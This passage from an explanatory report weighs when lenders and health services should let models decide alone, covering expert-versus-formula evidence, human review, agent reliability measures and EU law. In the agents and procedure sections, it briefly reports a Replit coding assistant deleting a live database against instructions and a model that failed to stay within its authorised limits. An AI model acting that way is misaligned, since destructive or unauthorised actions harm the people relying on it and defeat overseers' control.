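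Developers have another reason to be cautious with neural networks. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that even someone with the code, the data and every setting often cannot tell how training will turn out. They cite a 2010 experiment in which drawing the starting weights from a different range changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points. Developers now have better rules for choosing starting weights, so a gap of this size is less likely today, but they still have to train a network to find out how good it is.

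They can then decline to use it. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) introduced the wrapper described earlier, which replaces a model only if the new one does significantly better on validation data. On images of handwritten digits, fewer than 1 per cent of the wrapper's decisions made the model worse. The first premise is therefore true, but it matters mainly for developers who release updates without comparing them with the old version.

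### What an average can hide

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives an invented example of six self-driving systems that an operator can't choose between by average performance, because it is 62.5 per cent for all of them. One has trouble on winding roads and another in fog, so the operator could keep the first off mountain roads and the second at home on foggy days. Others fail in a pattern that no simple rule describes, which leaves the operator without a similar way to avoid their failures.

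Earlier sections describe real cases, including X-ray networks that failed one group of patients and larger language models that did worse on particular tasks. In each case, researchers found the failure by scoring groups or tasks separately. So the second premise is also true, but a team that checks separate scores as well as the average will miss fewer failures.

An update can still harm groups whose error rates nobody thought to measure separately. Suppose it raises the error rate from 10 to 30 per cent for a group that makes up 0.5 per cent of applicants. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average, which a small improvement among everyone else would cancel. The lender would probably learn of the problem only if members of the group complained and someone investigated.

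### How predictable performance has to be

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives several reasons for the third premise. People cannot control a system well if they don't know when it is likely to fail. Liability often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. Users who can't anticipate mistakes will trust the system too much or too little. The paper calls only for people to be able to predict whether an output will be good enough, because a system that writes or designs things would be pointless if they could predict every output.

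But sometimes it is enough to predict how many mistakes there will be without knowing where they will occur. An insurer can't tell which house will burn down, but it can predict roughly how many will and set aside the money. An email provider can let a spam filter act alone because users can look in the spam folder. In both cases, someone can put things right afterwards. But correctly predicting the error rate does little to help a family that has wrongly lost its home. So the premise is right, but the kind of predictability it calls for depends on whether people can undo the harm.

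### Measurement in place of a guarantee

A guarantee that error never rises with more data applies to a learning algorithm, but the lender is letting one trained model decide. If the lender tests that model and leaves it unchanged, the shape of the learning curve doesn't matter until the next update. Employers also let staff make decisions without proof that they improve with every case. A system that people have tested and continue to monitor can be reliable enough without that guarantee.

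How far this reply goes depends on how rare the worst mistakes must be. Suppose a model makes no serious mistake in $n$ independent test cases. If its true rate of serious mistakes is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

So 3,000 cases without a serious mistake support a claim of fewer than one in 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues list much stricter standards from other industries. One requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 failure-free tests to support. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and testing for that would take three billion hours, more than anyone can fly. Aviation engineers also rely on knowing how each part can fail, but they can analyse much less of a large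 network in this way.

Testing can support letting a system decide on ordinary loans, but it isn't enough on its own where rare disasters are concerned. Test results also go out of date, as the section on retraining showed. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that medical risk scores can stay in use unchanged for decades, although they become ineffective within years. A lender that gives a system decision authority based on a test should therefore set a date for that authority to expire.

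### The record of human judgement

If the model doesn't decide, a person will, and people make mistakes too. Researchers have compared expert judgement with formulas for a century. Recht describes an early example from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied prisoners who had come before the Illinois parole board. Burgess gave each man a point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

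Two prison psychiatrists judged the same kind of cases as Burgess's score. When they predicted that a man would violate parole, the first was right 30 per cent of the time and the second 51 per cent, against 51 per cent for the score. When they predicted that he would keep to his parole, the first was right 85 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent, against 86 per cent for the score. The psychiatrists could also mark a man as uncertain, whereas the score gave a prediction for everyone.

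*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined many comparisons of formulas with experts in health and human behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. According to Recht's account of the 136 comparisons, the formula was better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 per cent, the two were about equal in 48 per cent, and the expert was substantially better in fewer than 6 per cent. In some of the paper's analyses, the formula was clearly better in as few as 33 per cent of comparisons, but Grove and colleagues still found a large overall advantage for formulas.

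Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from how researchers keep score. Take all the applicants whose recorded data $x$ are the same, and let $q_x$ be the share who will default. Anyone who sees only those data has to give them all the same prediction $p$. If $S(p,y)$ is the penalty for predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$, the average penalty in the group is

$$q_x\,S(p,1)+(1-q_x)\,S(p,0).$$

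The best choice of $p$ depends only on the default rate $q_x$. With squared error, the derivative is $2(p-q_x)$, so the best prediction is $q_x$. Statistical methods are designed to estimate such rates from past cases, and an expert can do better only by knowing something that isn't in the data. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Someone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula that week. Judging by the record, experts don't seem to find enough real exceptions like this to make up for their other mistakes.

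Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied judges who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. The judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom an algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent failed to appear in court and 62.7 per cent were arrested again. When stricter judges jailed more people, they did not start with the riskiest. If they had followed the algorithm's predictions, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing fewer than half as many additional people.

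Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges react to noise as if it were information. Mullainathan, one of the economists behind the study, points out that the same judge treats similar cases differently from one day to the next. The estimated gains from using the algorithm are less certain than the judges' mistakes, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may also have aims that the algorithm leaves out, and Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the benefits depend on stating those aims clearly and making unbiased comparisons. Even so, a lender that keeps decisions with its staff because the model might get worse should check whether the staff decide any better than the model.

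### What the comparison leaves out

Comparisons between experts and formulas cover only questions with a few possible answers, machine-readable data and success measured by an average. Recht accepts the result under those conditions, but warns against forcing every decision into that form. The people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. Relying too much on formulas can also erode their users' expertise.

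Solove and Matsumi object to what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that machines should decide because people decide badly. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), they argue that machines make a different decision, rather than the same one with fewer mistakes, because they give more weight to whatever is easy to count and leave out moral judgement. This is a good reason for people to choose the goal and decide which mistakes are worse, but a weaker reason to distrust a formula that predicts missed payments once people have agreed that missed payments are what matters.

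*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that in many institutions that handle lending, hiring and admissions, the practical alternative to a model is a procedure rather than one person's judgement. Good procedures give reasons and let people correct errors. An applicant can tell a loan officer that her credit file is wrong, but an online form may have no field for that. In one case from the chapter, software for allocating carers asked whether a person had foot problems, and the assessor answered no because the person was an amputee.

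The chapter also describes how hundreds of British postmasters were convicted of theft or fraud over 20 years because of flawed software. That software did not learn from data, so none of the declines in this report could have caused the failure. The case shows that even ordinary software can do great harm if people can't successfully challenge it.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case against the common practice of predicting what individuals will do and basing decisions about them on the result. It argues that accurate predictions need not lead to good decisions. For example, a court can predict that a defendant will miss a court date without knowing whether a text message would prevent it. Other objections include that available data often measure the wrong thing and that a proper appeals process removes much of the saving. Wang says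 in Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful, instead of users having to show that it is.

The burden of proof belongs with the developer, because the developer has the data and chose to build the system. The objections do not show that informal judgement is better. A loan officer who turns down an applicant is also making a prediction, often from worse data and without a record that anyone can check.

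### How far anyone can predict a life

Wang and colleagues also argue that social outcomes are hard to predict with any method. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, September 2026) reports a large test of this, in which 147 researchers competed to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some of them also received official records on the whole population, with about four million people to train on. Their methods ranged from logistic regression to a language model.

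| Training data | Share of new parents found | Share of predicted parents who had a child | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population records, about 4 million people | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |
| Survey answers, about 1,000 people | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's score. But the survey model also had the lower squared error when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people.

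Predictions from the population records barely improved when the models were trained on more than 100,000 people, and combining the best models did not improve them either. All five leading models missed the same 21 per cent of new parents. By contrast, a simple formula based only on whether and when people intended to have a child scored 0.64 on the survey data.

Part of the remaining error comes from chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception, and estimated that the best possible score on the population records was between 0.88 and 0.96. The contest's result is far below that, so most of the remaining error must come from missing information, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance.

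These results don't show that loan defaults are equally unpredictable. A model can also be useful for setting priorities even if it is wrong about many individuals, and the best models here scored three times as high as a formula based on a few demographic facts. But an organisation that acted on the population model's predictions would have been wrong about 45 per cent of the people it expected to become parents. Asking those people would have helped more than collecting more records, which is a strong argument for letting people add information before a decision about them becomes final.

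### What human review can and cannot do

The usual compromise is to have a person check the model's decisions. Courts have accepted this for risk scores in sentencing. Solove and Matsumi describe a case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge use such a score because it gave the judge "more complete information". They doubt that more information always helps, since people often review algorithmic output badly.

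Experiments support some of that doubt. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also tended to lose on tasks that involved choosing between options, as a loan decision does. The experiments predate the newest AI systems, and many took place outside real workplaces, so the size of the effect could now differ.

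Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 loan decisions and a loan officer working alone would make 200. The officer reviews the model's answers, corrects 60 of its mistakes and wrongly overturns 80 of its 900 right answers. Together they make 120 mistakes, which is fewer than the officer would make alone but more than the model would.

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Adding a reviewer can also make a poor system look acceptable and leave the reviewer to take the blame. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, institutions should have to justify using it and show that their planned oversight works.

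This is a strong case against reviewers who only glance at the model's answer, but it applies less to reviewers who have something to add. A loan officer who sees the same file as the model will probably add little, but one who phones the applicant may learn that a missed payment was the bank's error. The lender should give reviewers time and new information, and focus their effort on cases where these are likely to matter.

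The lender can also test whether reviewers help. Suppose staff overrule the model on some applications and approve 70 per cent overall. A fair test compares defaults among those loans with defaults among the 70 per cent of applications that the model ranks safest, because a stricter reviewer will have fewer defaults simply by approving fewer loans. To learn whether the people its staff rejected would have repaid, the lender needs to approve a few of them at random, as in the previous section.

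### Capable agents that are not dependable

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching files or issuing refunds. It can quickly become more capable and still be too unreliable to work alone.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expresses their ability as a time horizon. This is the length of the tasks a system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

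METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task gets longer by a given proportion. If $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, the horizon at success rate $s$ is

$$t_s=h\Big(\frac{1-s}{s}\Big)^{k}.$$

The two estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 give $k\approx1.7$. For 99 per cent success, the formula then gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is not reliable, because it extends the curve far beyond the data that support it, and a few faulty test tasks would distort it. But it shows why a horizon of several hours does not justify leaving an agent alone with an important task for that long. Both horizons have grown rapidly since then, so higher reliability does follow, but on much shorter tasks.

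Rabanser and colleagues measured dependability more directly. They tested 15 models released over 24 months, up to mid-2026, on two sets of tasks: general research and file handling, and customer service for an airline. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail on purpose. Accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks.

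One of their measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task. If it succeeds at task $t$ in a share $\hat p_t$ of attempts, its consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

Two agents can each succeed 90 per cent of the time but differ in consistency. If one always completes the same 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other ten, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, its consistency is about 0.64, and it would complete a given task five times running only 59 per cent of the time. A company could safely leave the first agent alone with its 90 tasks, but it would need to check the second agent's work on every task.

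Consistency was low for all 15 models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The newer models were better at matching their stated confidence to their average accuracy, but on the general tasks they were no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. An agent that always reports 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time matches perfectly, but its confidence scores don't help a reviewer choose which answers to check.

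The most recent models did improve on harmful behaviour, breaking the customer service rules much less often, and most violations were mild. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues left harmful behaviour out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. The study was limited by its use of only 26 customer service tasks, one software setup for each set of tasks, and a language model to judge violations. It is good evidence that accuracy and dependability can diverge, but it does not show that they always do.

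In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Reuters. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. One company's decision is little evidence of how often new models have this problem, but it is an example of a developer testing a new version instead of assuming that it was fit for release.

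### An update to a screening programme

The value of an update also depends on whether a person reviews the system's output or the system decides alone. Suppose a health service uses a model to screen 100,000 people for a disease that 1 per cent of them have. An update raises the share of true cases it detects from 80 to 90 per cent, but raises the share of healthy people it wrongly flags from 5 to 7 per cent.

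| | Current model | Updated model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 800 | 900 | +100 |
| True cases missed | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| Healthy people flagged | 4,950 | 6,930 | +1,980 |
| Flagged people who have the disease | 13.9% | 11.5% | −2.4 points |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 93.0% | −1.9 points |

The update finds 100 more cases and wrongly flags 1,980 more people. Requiring every update to raise accuracy would rule this one out, though most people would want it if a flag led only to a cheap, harmless second test. The update is worthwhile if missing a case is at least 19.8 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. How much worse a missed case is depends on what happens after the flag, so the developer can't determine it from the test results.

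If every flag led straight to an operation, the update would result in surgery for 1,980 more healthy people. Suppose instead that doctors review each flag, correctly clear 90 per cent of the healthy people and mistakenly clear 5 per cent of the sick. The update leads to treatment for 95 more sick people and 198 more healthy ones. But the doctors have 7,830 flags to review instead of 5,750. If they had 15 minutes per flag before, the same staff now have 11, and their reviews may get worse.

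The health service could also change the score at which the updated model flags someone. If the scores of sick and healthy people follow normal distributions with equal spread, the updated model could detect about 87 per cent of cases while still flagging only 5 per cent of healthy people. That would find 67 more cases than the current model with no additional false alarms. The service should compare versions at the same false alarm rate before it accepts a trade between missed cases and false alarms.

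The same update could be a poor choice for another population. If only 0.1 per cent of people had the disease, it would find ten more cases but wrongly flag 1,998 more people. Good results in a specialist clinic are therefore not enough to justify letting a system make decisions when screening the general public.

### What the law requires in October 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

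This rule can also apply to a company whose score informs someone else's formal decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also limit the risk that biased outputs will be used to train it further.

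These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

In 2026, California banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire workers. As with Article 22, the protection depends on how carefully a person reviews each decision. Workers gain very little if a manager approves 200 dismissals in an afternoon.

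None of these laws requires proof that every new version is better than the last, though Article 15 comes closest by requiring consistent performance. The laws do require some human involvement where the evidence on accuracy alone might favour the machine, and the evidence on oversight suggests that organisations should treat that requirement as a minimum.

### A procedure for choosing

The lender should make this choice separately for each kind of decision, because the same model may be fit to decide some matters alone and only to advise on others. If the law requires a human decision, the lender cannot let the model decide alone.

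1. **Check that a prediction would answer the question.** Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, recommend questioning both the task and the data before building anything. The meaning of the labels is a good place to start. Scientific American describes an experiment in which some people judged whether clothes broke a dress code, while others only described the clothes. Models trained on the descriptions gave harsher verdicts under the same code. If the labels record something other than the decision the lender wants to make, the model should at most give advice.

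2. **Ask what it would take to undo a mistake.** Count the time as well as the money. A lender can correct a wrong valuation within a day, but the buyer may already have lost the flat. Agents need particular care here, because they can do permanent damage in seconds. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

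3. **Find out whether anyone can measure the mistakes.** The lender needs enough recent cases with known outcomes, including cases from small groups, to detect a failure rate that it would consider unacceptable. If outcomes take five years to arrive, or arrive only for approved applicants, it can't yet know how well the model decides.

4. **Tie authority to a tested version.** Every update should start without authority and regain it by passing the same tests, including a limit on newly wrong decisions. If a supplier can change the model without notice, the lender should keep it in an advisory role.

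5. **Set up an appeal that can succeed.** The person hearing it should be able to consider facts that the model never saw and reverse the decision before the harm is done. The lender should track how many appeals succeed, since a rise after an update may reveal a failure that the tests missed. Few appeals are not proof of few mistakes, because many people won't know that they can appeal.

The least favourable answer should set the limit, since a good appeals process can't make up for harm that nobody can undo.

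| | Advice only | Decision with review | Decision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing a mistake | Impossible or very costly | Possible if someone notices in time | Quick and cheap |
| Measuring mistakes | Outcomes are rare, slow or missing | Enough outcomes to test the model and its reviewers | Large recent tests, with separate results for small groups |
| Updates | The supplier may change the model without notice | The lender tests every version first | The lender tests every version, and authority expires without a new test |
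| Appeal | The person deciding hears objections directly | Reviewers can consider new facts | Someone else can reverse the decision in time |

The lender could place approving a small overdraft in the last column, because it can lower the limit later and will soon see who repays. Refusing a mortgage belongs under review at most, with a phone call to the applicant before the refusal becomes final. People should decide whether to repossess a home, and they may use the model's forecast as one piece of evidence.

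Before relying on review, the lender should mix some cases with known mistakes into the reviewers' work and count how many mistakes they catch. If the reviewers miss most of them, the model is in effect deciding alone, and the lender should either improve the review or hold the model to the standards in the last column.
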